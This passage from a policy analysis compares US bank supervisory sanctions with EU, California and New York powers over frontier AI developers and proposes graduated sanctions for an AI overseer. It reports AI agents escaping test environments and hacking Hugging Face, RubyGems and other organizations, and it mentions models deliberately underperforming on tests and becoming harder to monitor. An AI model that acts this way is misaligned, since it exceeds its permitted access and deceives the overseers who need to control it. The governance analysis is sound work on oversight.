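Trivial findings can be expensive for banks, some of which hire consultants at up to $1,200 an hour to deal with MRAs, according to the OCC. The Federal Reserve OIG found that agencies also kept some findings open long after banks had fixed the problem. This made the number of unresolved problems look higher than it was.

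Another complaint is that examiners made rules in secret. An examiner could in effect turn a preferred practice into a requirement for one bank, without the public notice and comment that a regulation requires. The joint rule limits this power. Examiners must now give a bank the facts and reasoning behind an MRA, which helps the bank appeal, and they cannot demand the best practice they have seen elsewhere.

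Outsiders now know more about the tests, but they still cannot see much of how supervisors apply them. The OCC and the FDIC refused to publish a list of prudent standards or define "material" in numbers, so examiners will settle in confidential letters what both terms mean. The Fed's standards came from a staff memo, and the public did not get to comment on them first.

### The objection that supervisors will act too late

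Opponents argue that governance usually fails before a bank loses money. Weak policies, poor records and an inattentive board may be early signs of trouble, and some commenters said supervision would be pointless if it began only when serious harm was already likely. The OCC and the FDIC replied that commenters had asserted a link between weak procedures and financial risk without demonstrating it, and that the claim did not match the agencies' experience.

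That reply is too dismissive. At SVB, managers changed the assumptions in their risk models when the results looked bad, and the board did not hold them accountable. Wells Fargo's weak governance allowed years of customer abuse, although it never endangered the bank. The agencies cited no figures to show that bad governance rarely leads to losses, though these two cases do not show how often it does.

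The agencies have a better answer on timing. Examiners can issue an MRA before harm becomes likely, and even under the stricter definition they can consider what will happen if a practice continues. Commenters worried in particular about disasters that are improbable but very costly. The clause on the insurance fund may cover some of them, because a practice need only be likely to present a material *risk* of loss to the fund. Operating without a workable plan for emergency funding could meet that test even if a run on the bank is improbable.

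The agencies apply this reasoning to SVB, arguing that throughout 2022 examiners could reasonably have foreseen a large rise in interest rates, and that a bank's vulnerability to one could have justified an MRA. This argument concerns the lower MRA standard, so it does not establish that SVB's conduct would have met the stricter test for a public order early enough to save the bank.

The claim is plausible, but examiners did not need a new standard to issue that MRA. They overlooked the interest rate risk until late 2022. Their earlier findings on liquidity would probably also pass the new test, but examiners failed to escalate them. The three findings on SVB's governance in May 2022 would be harder to justify now, unless examiners could connect each one to a probable loss. The new standards might have freed up time for the right risks, but they would also have required more evidence from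 supervisors who already hesitated because they thought they had too little.

The agencies gave weaker replies to two other objections. Commenters feared that banks would neglect controls to improve their short-term financial results, and the agencies answered that they expected banks to operate prudently. Commenters also pointed out that a large bank can spread problems through the financial system without suffering much itself. The agencies treated this as a separate subject, though they thought a focus on serious risks at each bank would strengthen the whole system.

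### Wells Fargo under the new tests

This section applies the 2026 tests to what supervisors knew about Wells Fargo between 2015 and 2018. The comparison is this report's analysis, not an agency's finding. It treats the two grounds separately because they lead to different results.

| Action | Case based on financial harm | Case based on violations of law | Probable result today |
|---|---|---|---|
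| OCC's April 2015 MRA on the lack of a framework for overseeing sales | Weak | None established yet | Observation |
| OCC's five MRAs of June 2015 on oversight of sales | Arguable | Strong on the facts, but the main laws belong to the CFPB | Some MRAs, if other laws applied |
| OCC's September 2016 order | Weak | As above | Order possible, but on different grounds |
| Fed's February 2018 order and asset cap | Weak | Arguable, under the Fed's rule on risk management | Possible, but more open to challenge |

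Supervisors could easily have shown that Wells Fargo's conduct was imprudent, since the bank dismissed thousands of people over its sales quotas but kept the quotas. They would have had much more difficulty showing material financial harm, because the 2016 penalties came to less than 1 percent of the bank's 2015 profit.

The $3 billion settlement of 2020 was much larger, at about 14 percent of the bank's 2017 profit. After Los Angeles sued in May 2015, an examiner could have argued that a large penalty was reasonably foreseeable. The adjustment for size would have helped, since it lets examiners consider harm to one business line at a very large bank. But when the agencies proposed the rule, they said a practice should affect a bank's finances "directly, clearly, and predictably". A penalty depends on what prosecutors and regulators later decide, so the bank could have called the connection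 speculative.

The OCC could therefore have argued for an MRA for financial harm by the middle of 2015, but a finding that the bank had engaged in an unsafe or unsound practice would probably have failed. The OCC also could not have relied on the profit the bank later lost because of the asset cap, since losses caused by a sanction cannot justify imposing it.

The case based on violations of law was far stronger. By 2016 Wells Fargo's own analysis had identified about 2 million deposit and credit card accounts that customers might not have authorized. The abuses were widespread in the retail division, and customers were owed money, so the facts fit the first three groups of substantive violations. But Wells Fargo was far above the $10 billion threshold, so the OCC could not have based an MRA on federal consumer finance law. It would have had to find another banking law that the conduct broke,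 perhaps one on the accuracy of bank records. The CFPB could still have acted, as it did in 2016, so the result would have depended more on its willingness to enforce the law.

Examiners would also have needed evidence of actual violations. The OCC's April 2015 finding concerned a weakness in governance and did not prove that anyone had broken the law. Today it would probably become an observation, which the bank could ignore. But the need for evidence might push examiners to check individual accounts and complaints, which the OCC failed to do for years.

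The joint rule would not have applied to the Fed's 2018 order, because it does not bind the Fed or cover Wells Fargo's parent company. The April 2026 memo would still have been an obstacle, because Wells Fargo was profitable and well funded, and staff could hardly have shown an abnormal probability of abnormal harm to its finances.

The Fed would have had two ways around this. It could have based the action on a violation of its regulation on risk management at large holding companies, which the order also cited, because the memo's standards of probability and severity do not apply to violations. The vice chair could also have made an exception. The Fed could still impose such a cap, but the decision would depend more on one official, and the company would have more reason to refuse to consent. Even if the Fed imposed the cap, staff could have ended the order under the memo's approach without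 testing whether the repairs would last.

The changes would have affected the other two banks differently. TD violated anti-money-laundering law, and Congress requires an order for such violations, so the OCC would still have had firm grounds to act in 2024. Citigroup's 2020 orders were based largely on poor data and weak risk controls. To issue them today, the OCC would need to show probable financial harm or rely on violations of law, and the Fed would need to do the same under its own standards unless the vice chair granted an exception.

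## The sanctions that AI regulators hold today

The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained its first power to penalize developers of advanced AI models in August 2026, the same month that the OCC and the FDIC narrowed their grounds for sanctions. The power comes from a part of the EU's AI Act that the Commission enforces through its AI Office. California and New York have also passed laws on these developers, but those laws rely mainly on disclosure and carry much smaller fines. Separately, Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading US developers, have let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and these evaluators can publish criticism but cannot penalize anyone.

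### The European Commission's powers, step by step

The Act covers providers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and serve as the basis for other companies' products. Every provider must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act classifies as posing "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce dangers such as cyberattacks, assistance with biological weapons and loss of human control.

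These duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission had no power to enforce them until August 2, 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). For models already on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts only in August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

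The AI Office normally begins with informal talks, which the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues", and keeps its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. It has no intermediate step equivalent to a bank examiner's MRA.

The first formal power is the information request. Under Article 91 of the Act, the Commission can demand a developer's documentation and anything else it needs to assess compliance. The request must set a deadline and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer beforehand.

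If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model under Article 92, after consulting a board of EU member states. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests and can demand access to the model, including its source code.

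The Commission spelled out this access in its procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on August 10. It can ask for the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, and for every level of access the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. If the Commission has enough people to use this access, it does not have to rely on managers' assurances the way the OCC did at Wells Fargo.

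Under Article 93, the Commission can then request three kinds of measures:

- steps to comply with the duties that apply to all providers;
- measures to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern";
- restriction of the model's availability on the EU market, or its withdrawal or recall.

Although the article uses the word "request", the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. Oddly, the Commission must evaluate a model before it can require the developer to reduce a systemic risk, but the article does not expressly require an evaluation before a withdrawal. A court would probably still expect strong evidence for such a severe step.

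A developer can try to avoid required measures by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. If the commitments address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this procedure to EU competition law, where companies can settle a case without a formal finding that they broke the rules. The procedure also resembles a bank's consent order. The Commission can reopen the case if the developer breaks its commitments or they prove ineffective.

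Fines come under Article 101. The maximum is 3 percent of the developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the limit once turnover passes €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. The Commission must show that the developer intentionally or negligently did one of four things:

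- broke the relevant rules of the Act;
- ignored an information request or gave a false, incomplete or misleading answer;
- failed to carry out a requested measure;
- refused access for an evaluation.

Christoph gives a maximum fine of 1 percent for withholding information or access, but Article 101 applies the 3 percent limit to all four grounds for a fine.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission generally has five years after the conduct to impose a fine. Each new step in its investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time the case spends in court.

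The size of a fine depends partly on how long the infringement lasted, but it does not grow automatically with each day of delay. Article 101 mentions in passing periodic penalty payments, which would grow that way, but it only empowers the Commission to impose fines. Without a clear equivalent of the daily penalties that banks face, the Commission would probably have to bring another case to keep pressing a developer that paid a fine and changed nothing.

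In an emergency, the Commission can act faster by ordering interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. To do this, it needs preliminary evidence of an infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A US bank supervisor must file charges before it can issue a temporary order. But the Commission's power to order interim measures appears in its procedural rules and not in Articles 91 to 93 or 101 of the Act, so a developer might argue that the Commission gave itself a power that the Act does not grant.

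The Commission does not have to take these steps in a fixed order. It can fine a developer for breaking the rules without first requesting measures, and it can request measures without opening formal proceedings. Like the bank supervisors, it can also wait, because no missed deadline or test result requires it to move to a stronger sanction.

The AI Office also has few people to do this work. About 40 of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Fed approved a team of 20 for Silicon Valley Bank alone and still acted too late. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

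### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

By December 6, 2026, the Commission had not opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

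The inquiries concern AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) that broke out of test environments and hacked other organizations. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. In September, Google reported that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test. The reported plans for formal investigations name only OpenAI and Anthropic.

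The Commission's first known requests came soon after it gained its powers. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported them on September 9 but did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said some developers had not received a request because the Commission had recently been in close dialogue with them.

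In October, Euronews reported that the inquiries over the hacks concerned OpenAI and Anthropic (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. The AI Office had therefore moved from voluntary cooperation to compulsory requests within about ten weeks of gaining the power to make them. The OCC took five years to get from its first meeting about Wells Fargo's sales practices to an MRA on them.

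The Commission then asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which summarizes reporting by the news outlet Rapporteur. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

In May, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. According to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit the incident report that the Act required. This possible violation is much easier to prove than a poor risk assessment. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach.

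The RubyGems and Hugging Face incidents both happened before August 2, 2026, the date the Commission gained the power to impose fines. The duties already applied at the time of the incidents, but a company could argue that a fine for that earlier conduct would be retroactive. The argument would be weaker if the Commission found that the company's risk assessments were still inadequate after August 2.

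The Commission's record with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, suggests that a formal investigation would not quickly lead to a fine. Christoph notes that the Commission opened a case against X, formerly Twitter, within months of the law's main duties taking effect, and soon opened others. None led to a fine in the first year. He thinks the cases still made platforms take the law more seriously.

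Several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell want the Commission to go further. In an open letter reported by Uuk, they urged EU leaders to support every step from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to verify what developers tell it, because the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations.

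### The dispute over research

The companies' best defense may be that the Act does not cover the models involved. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model, quoted by the Future of Life Institute, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". If an unreleased model hacks someone during a test, the developer can argue that the Act did not yet apply to it.

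The Commission rejects such a narrow reading. It told Soares that the duties on advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. He describes the Act as product legislation, centered on the moment a company puts something on the market. On that view, the Commission is trying to use a product law to regulate what happens in a laboratory.

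The exemption's wording favors the companies, but other parts of the Act support the Commission. Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are *developing* one of the most advanced models. That duty would make little sense if the Act did not apply to a model until its release. The exemption also covers only models that are not yet on the market, so it would not obviously protect a test of a model that customers were already using.

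Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that developers may not have to report future ones. If so, the result of a case could depend on which model a developer was testing, even if the harm to the victim was the same.

Even a broad exemption would probably not end the inquiries. OpenAI and Anthropic have other models on the EU market, so they would still be providers under the Act. The Commission can presumably question them about their safety practices and fine them for misleading answers.

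The exemption matters more for the strongest sanction, withdrawing a model from the market, which has no effect if the model was never on it. A developer can also retire the model involved in an incident and carry on with its successor. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, made this point to Soares and suggested that regulators could restrict a model's internet access until the developer fixes the problem. That would address the escapes directly, but the Commission would have to evaluate the model before it could require the restriction as a way of reducing systemic risk.

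### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to those that also have annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report when they release a new model and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

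All developers above the computing threshold must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model counts if it undermines the developer's controls and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless it occurs in a test designed to provoke it. A hack that injures nobody, like the one on Hugging Face, would often not count.

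The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, that is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue, and for the largest companies it is trivial. The law does not let the state order changes to a model or take one off the market.

SB 53 lets the attorney general seek a penalty when a large developer breaks its own published framework. This makes company policy enforceable, a useful feature that banks' private commitments lack. The weakness is that the developer writes the framework and can change it later, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

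When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, she and the legislature agreed on changes under which it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. If a developer fails to report or makes false statements, the attorney general will be able to sue it for up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

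The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 was much tougher. It set penalties of up to $10 million and $30 million and prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The agreed changes removed that prohibition, which was the closest either state came to having the power to keep a dangerous model off the market.

New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises state-chartered banks and insurers, will also house a new office that assesses large AI developers and publishes annual reports. The department already knows how to examine a company over many years and follow up on its weaknesses. But its authority over banks comes from banking law, and the RAISE Act does not give the new office the same range of sanctions against AI developers. The office's staff will also need technical skills that bank examiners rarely have.

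Federal law could still change this arrangement. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, no federal statute set comparable duties for AI developers or overrode the state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked his advisers to propose a federal law that would override many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the threat to SB 53 and the RAISE Act comes from the courts and Congress. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, partly because of voters' concern about AI and data centers, according to a Financial Times article summarized by Uuk. The new Congress may be less willing to override state rules without replacing them.

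### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. In its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic compared them to the bank examiners who work permanently inside large banks. The company cannot block METR's reports, but it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

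OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI explained in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that each organization will work within an agreed scope and publish its own conclusions. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The comparison with bank examiners is fair as far as access goes. An evaluator who works alongside employees can notice problems that would never appear in a document prepared for a regulator. The evaluators can also tell the public what they found, which bank examiners normally cannot do.

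But they cannot order corrections, set binding deadlines, impose fines or stop a release, and their access comes from an agreement with the company, not from a law. Their main influence is the embarrassment that a critical report could cause. That influence may be considerable, since OpenAI and Anthropic both depend on public trust, but a company under pressure to release a model could decide to put up with the criticism.

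Embedded evaluators' findings could still help a regulator that does have sanctions. The Commission can read a published report and then demand the underlying documents. It also has a confidential reporting tool for people who work with AI developers. Embedded evaluators might be able to use it, although their agreements could limit what they may disclose. The Commission would find it harder to hire them as its own independent experts, because before appointing an expert it must consider any contracts that person had with the developer over at least the previous 12 months.

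### How these powers compare with the bank measures

The Commission has a version of most of the formal measures that bank supervisors use, while the two states have little beyond fines and publicity. None of these AI regulators has an express power to remove an executive or limit a company's growth, and none is required to act when a developer crosses a set threshold.

| Bank measure | European Commission | California and New York | Is there a counterpart? |
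|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisory observation | Comments in informal dialogues | New York's assessments and annual reports | Yes; embedded evaluators' reports are similar but come from private bodies |
| MRA or MRIA | No separate written finding that requires correction | None | No |
| Commitment letter or memorandum of understanding | Voluntary code of practice | Developer's own safety framework, which California can enforce | Partly |
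| Written agreement or consent order | Commitments made binding under Article 93 | None | EU only |
| Cease-and-desist order | Measures requested under Article 93, backed by fines | None | EU only |
| Temporary order | Interim measures under the 2026 procedural rules | None | EU only, and open to legal challenge |
| Civil money penalty | Up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, under Article 101 | Up to $1 million per violation in California; $1 million, then $3 million, in New York | Yes, but without the banks' express daily penalties |
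| Removal or ban of an individual | None | None | No |
| Asset cap or other growth limit | Can restrict a model's availability, but has no express power to limit a company's size or computing power | None | No |
| Prompt corrective action | No automatic restrictions | None | No |
| Termination of deposit insurance | Withdrawal or recall of a model under Article 93 | No power to withdraw a model | Partly, in the EU; the developer can keep operating |

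## Which graduated sanctions an AI overseer would need

A legislature that gave an AI overseer the measures missing from today's laws would also have to decide how those measures should work together. The best-known theory comes from *Responsive Regulation*, a 1992 book by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite. They argued that regulators should begin with persuasion and turn to harsher measures only if a company does not cooperate. They pictured the measures as a pyramid, with persuasion and warnings at the wide base, then civil and criminal penalties, and the suspension and loss of a license at the top.

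### Why a severe sanction makes mild ones work

Suppose a developer would save $50 million by ignoring a warning, and the regulator's only other option is to revoke a license worth $10 billion. The developer might think the chance of revocation is only one in a thousand, because it would hurt millions of customers. The expected cost of ignoring the warning is then $10 million, so the developer has no financial reason to comply. Now suppose the regulator can also delay a product, which would cost the developer $200 million. If the developer sees a 50 percent chance of a delay, the expected cost rises to at least $100 million, and complying becomes cheaper. The most severe sanction still matters, because without it the developer could accept the delay and keep ignoring the warning.

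Braithwaite, in *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy*, called a regulator with great but rarely used powers a "benign big gun". It can rely on persuasion because companies know it has stronger powers. The theory allows for companies that care about more than money. Managers who want to obey the law may resent threats, and a regulator that starts with persuasion keeps their goodwill.

Braithwaite's web page *Responsive Regulation* lists several studies as evidence that the approach works, including a 2016 review of research on deterring corporate crime. The bank cases support the theory less clearly. The Fed already had the power to limit Wells Fargo's growth in 2013, but the company still did not do what it had promised in its private memorandum. Having a sanction available does little to support persuasion if nobody expects the regulator to use it.

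*Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2007) brings together many of the problems other scholars have found with the pyramid. When one failure could be catastrophic, a regulator may have to start near the top. Regulators also fail to escalate because they lack staff, evidence or political support, as happened at SVB. Some companies hardly respond to regulators, because competition or their own culture influences them more. That could easily be true of AI developers racing to release better models.

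Braithwaite later adjusted the theory to allow for different kinds of company. Regulators would still start by negotiating, but they would deter companies that calculate the cost of breaking the rules and take away the licenses of incompetent or irrational ones. This is sensible, but a regulator may not know which kind it faces, and Wells Fargo's managers were partly calculating and partly incompetent.

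The pyramid can also be unfair, because a company that causes widespread harm but cooperates may be punished less harshly than one that disputes a small violation. An AI overseer could reduce this problem by choosing its first measure based on how serious the failure is, and deciding how quickly to move to the next based on how well the developer cooperates.

### What the published proposals would allow

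In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) suggested public supervision of AI developers, through either an authority that could punish noncompliance or a licensing system.

Peter Wills borrows more directly from banking in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, which proposes a law barring companies from activities such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power unless they accept supervision. Supervisors could read internal documents, interview employees and observe meetings. At first they would mainly spread good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in extreme cases, revoke a license. The essay *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* quotes a similar list of powers from Wills's longer paper, and that list also includes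 the power to "undo" a deployment.

These powers would cover models that a company uses only internally. But Wills leaves supervisors to judge when to move from one measure to the next, and the Fed's supervisors used similar discretion badly at SVB. Wills recognizes the danger, and the longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, supports supervision only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the aim and the aim outweighs the risks of giving officials so much discretion.

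Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, focus on whom to supervise. They would regulate large companies rather than particular models, for example any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. A supervisor could then address risks that don't come from any one model, such as poor vetting of employees or secretly dropping an internal safeguard. They describe possible duties ranging from public disclosure to operating licenses and constant inspection, as at nuclear power plants. In between, a developer might have to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board. They endorse none of these options and do not propose a scale of sanctions.

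The proposal closest to prompt corrective action comes from Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*. It adapts Basel III, the international standards under which banks need more capital if they take more risk. AI developers would need stronger precautions instead of more capital. One of three measures in the proposal estimates how much damage a model could do if it did not behave as intended:

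E = C × A × R

C is the effective computing power used in training, A is the model's autonomy, and R is its reach, meaning the share of users and other systems it could affect. A and R run from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry. A model with C = 100, A = 0.8 and R = 0.1 has a score of 8. If the company connects the model to many more of its internal systems and R rises to 0.5, the score rises to 40.

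The other two measures are the hours of expert testing and how consistently the model behaves under pressure. Bad results would lead to stricter controls, including isolation from networks, limits on the tools a model can use, slower deployment and more audits. Developers would have a reason to understate their scores, much as SVB's managers changed the assumptions in their risk models. Mehta would therefore use standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, and penalties for misreporting. But the proposal offers more controls than sanctions, because it assumes that the major developers comply and leaves persistent refusal to later work.

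### A sequence for an AI overseer

The sequence below is an analysis based on the bank cases and does not describe any existing law or published proposal. It assumes a national overseer with a governing board of several members, examiners who work continuously with each large developer, and the power to test unreleased models. The time limits are illustrative.

| Measure | Trigger | Decision-maker | Evidence of repair | Appeal | Release condition |
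|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential finding with a deadline | A safety control fails a test, or the developer breaks its own safety rules | Lead examiner | Examiners repeat the failed test | Review by officials outside the team | The control passes |
| Notice to the board | A missed deadline, or suspicion of senior managers | Head of supervision | Report by independent directors, checked by examiners | Review by officials outside the team | The control passes and directors have dealt with the cause of the delay |
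| Written commitment | A second missed deadline | Head of supervision and the developer's board | Test results at each milestone | None, since the developer agrees to it | The developer meets every milestone |
| Public order | A broken commitment, a false statement or a serious violation | Overseer's governing board, by recorded vote | Tests by examiners and outside experts | Hearing, then court | The repair has worked for a set period |
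| Limits on growth or release | A missed deadline in the order, or no reliable control over a more capable model | Governing board | Trial use under close monitoring | Fast court review | The board lifts each limit when the related control passes |
| Removal of executives | Serious personal misconduct, such as bypassing controls or misleading examiners | Governing board, after a hearing before an independent judge | Proof that the person has lost all access | Court | The ban expires, or the person wins reinstatement |
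| Suspension of a model or of all development | Imminent risk of severe harm, or a breach of the growth limits | Governing board, or its chair alone for up to 7 days | Independent tests on isolated computers | Court hearing within 10 days | The tests succeed, or the suspension expires without renewal |

In an ordinary case, the developer would have 30 days to correct a finding and another 15 after the overseer notified the board. The written commitment would allow 45 more days, and the public order another 30. A developer that fixed nothing would therefore face limits on its growth or releases after about four months, whereas Wells Fargo's cap came more than four years after its 2013 memorandum.

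After each missed deadline, the overseer would have to use the next measure unless its governing board voted to wait and recorded its reasons. TD's order, by contrast, names a further sanction but lets the OCC decide whether to use it. Disagreement among officials stalled SVB's memorandum, but under the proposed rule disagreement alone would not stop escalation. The overseer could skip steps in an emergency or after serious misconduct.

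The triggers depend on failed controls rather than on the discovery of a dangerous ability. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that a law that applied only when a developer found dangerous properties in a model would give developers a reason not to look for them. So a developer that promptly reports its own problem, even an embarrassing one, should normally receive a confidential finding. The overseer also should not have to show financial harm, although the OCC and the FDIC now have to do so to find a practice unsafe or unsound. A weakness in the control of an AI model might cost the company nothing until it causes a disaster.

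The overseer should send the board notice directly to the independent directors, to avoid repeating the OCC's mistake of sending its 2015 findings to Wells Fargo's chief executive.

Validating a repair will often be harder at an AI developer than at a bank. An examiner can check whether a bank has pledged the same securities twice, but Mehta cites research showing that AI models can deliberately underperform on tests they recognize. Examiners therefore need tests that neither the developer nor the model has seen, and should watch how the model behaves in ordinary use. The difficulty of validating repairs is a good reason to lift restrictions in stages.

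In the United States, the right of appeal would have to meet constitutional standards. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that procedural due process requires the government to define clearly when developers acquire a legal interest in their models. A law that left this vague would invite lawsuits over whether the overseer should have held a hearing before restricting a model.

### What a growth cap could limit

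The Fed could cap Wells Fargo's assets because banks already report them every quarter under common accounting rules. AI developers have no single equivalent measure. An overseer could limit how much computing power a developer uses, which models it releases, how it uses models internally, or how many customers it serves.

| What the cap limits | Can the overseer measure it? | Main way around it | Harm to existing users |
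|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | Partly, with complicated counting rules | Better algorithms, smaller models or more computing power after training | None at first |
| Total computing power | Fairly well, from chips, electricity use and spending | Affiliates and rented computers | Slower or rationed service as demand grows |
| New releases | Yes | Presenting a new model as an update | They keep the old model but miss improvements |
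| Internal use of unreleased models | Only with access to logs and staff | Unrecorded use or secret copies | None directly |
| Customers | Yes | Resellers, or more use by each customer | None, but new customers must go elsewhere |

An overseer can express a cap on training as a number of computing operations, but Ball and Ramakrishnan list several things that are hard to count. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, restart a failed training run, or let a model keep learning after release. The overseer would have to decide how much of this work to include, and developers could adjust their methods to stay just below the limit.

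Efficiency gains are a bigger problem because they let a developer achieve more with the same computing power, which loosens a fixed cap. If efficiency doubles every year, a developer under a fixed cap can do the equivalent of 8 times as much training after three years and 128 times as much after seven, about as long as Wells Fargo was under its cap. To keep the effective limit steady at that rate, the overseer would have to halve the cap every year. It would also have to estimate the efficiency gains, which vary by task and depend on methods that companies keep secret.

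A developer can also improve results without more training. OpenAI showed this in 2024 with o1, a model that performed better on many tasks when it had more time and computing power to answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the much smaller o1-mini could beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. A company could also run hundreds of small models together, each below the training limit.

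A cap on total computing power would prevent some of this evasion, because it would cover running models as well as training them. The overseer could count chips and check electricity use and spending. The campaign group ControlAI has proposed that licensed companies track hardware and verify their customers' identities, which would help reveal rented capacity. To stop a developer from moving work to an affiliate, the overseer could use bank regulators' tests for whether two companies are under common control.

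But efficiency gains would weaken this cap too, and the cap could hurt users. A developer needs the same chips to train new models and to serve customers. As demand grew, it would have to ration its service or cut something else, possibly safety testing, which brings in no revenue. Critics of the Wells Fargo cap similarly complained that it encouraged the bank to give up its safest assets. The overseer could set a minimum amount of computing power for safety work, but the developer might then label other research as safety work.

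Limits on releases are easier to enforce, as the US government showed in June 2026. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a think tank, reports that the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and forced the company to remove them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. People lost access to Anthropic's models, but OpenAI's customers could presumably keep using its older ones.

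A ban on new releases would therefore usually do less harm than withdrawing an existing model. The overseer would need to define a release broadly enough to cover any update that makes a model substantially more capable, with an exception for security fixes. The ban's serious weakness is that the developer could keep using stronger models internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a company that uses an unreleased model to make money on financial markets. According to the essay on continuous supervision, the most serious future risks are likely to come from developers using their most advanced models for AI research.

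Limits on internal use would address those risks directly. The overseer could restrict how many people or automated agents use a model, what systems it can reach and what tasks it performs. Enforcing these limits requires close inspection, because outsiders cannot see a company's internal work. The limits could also slow the repair if the developer needs the model to find and fix weaknesses, so the order should list permitted safety work.

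A cap on the number of customers is easy to check, but it does little to limit what a model can do or how the developer uses it. It makes most sense when the main problem is that the company cannot monitor misuse by a growing number of people.

The best default is a ban on new releases, with limits on internal use of unreleased models. Existing customers would keep their service, as they did at Wells Fargo, and delay would hurt the developer more as competitors released better products. If the developer still made no progress, the overseer could cap its total computing power. A training cap is the weakest choice for a long sanction unless the overseer can revise it often.

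### When executives bypass the controls

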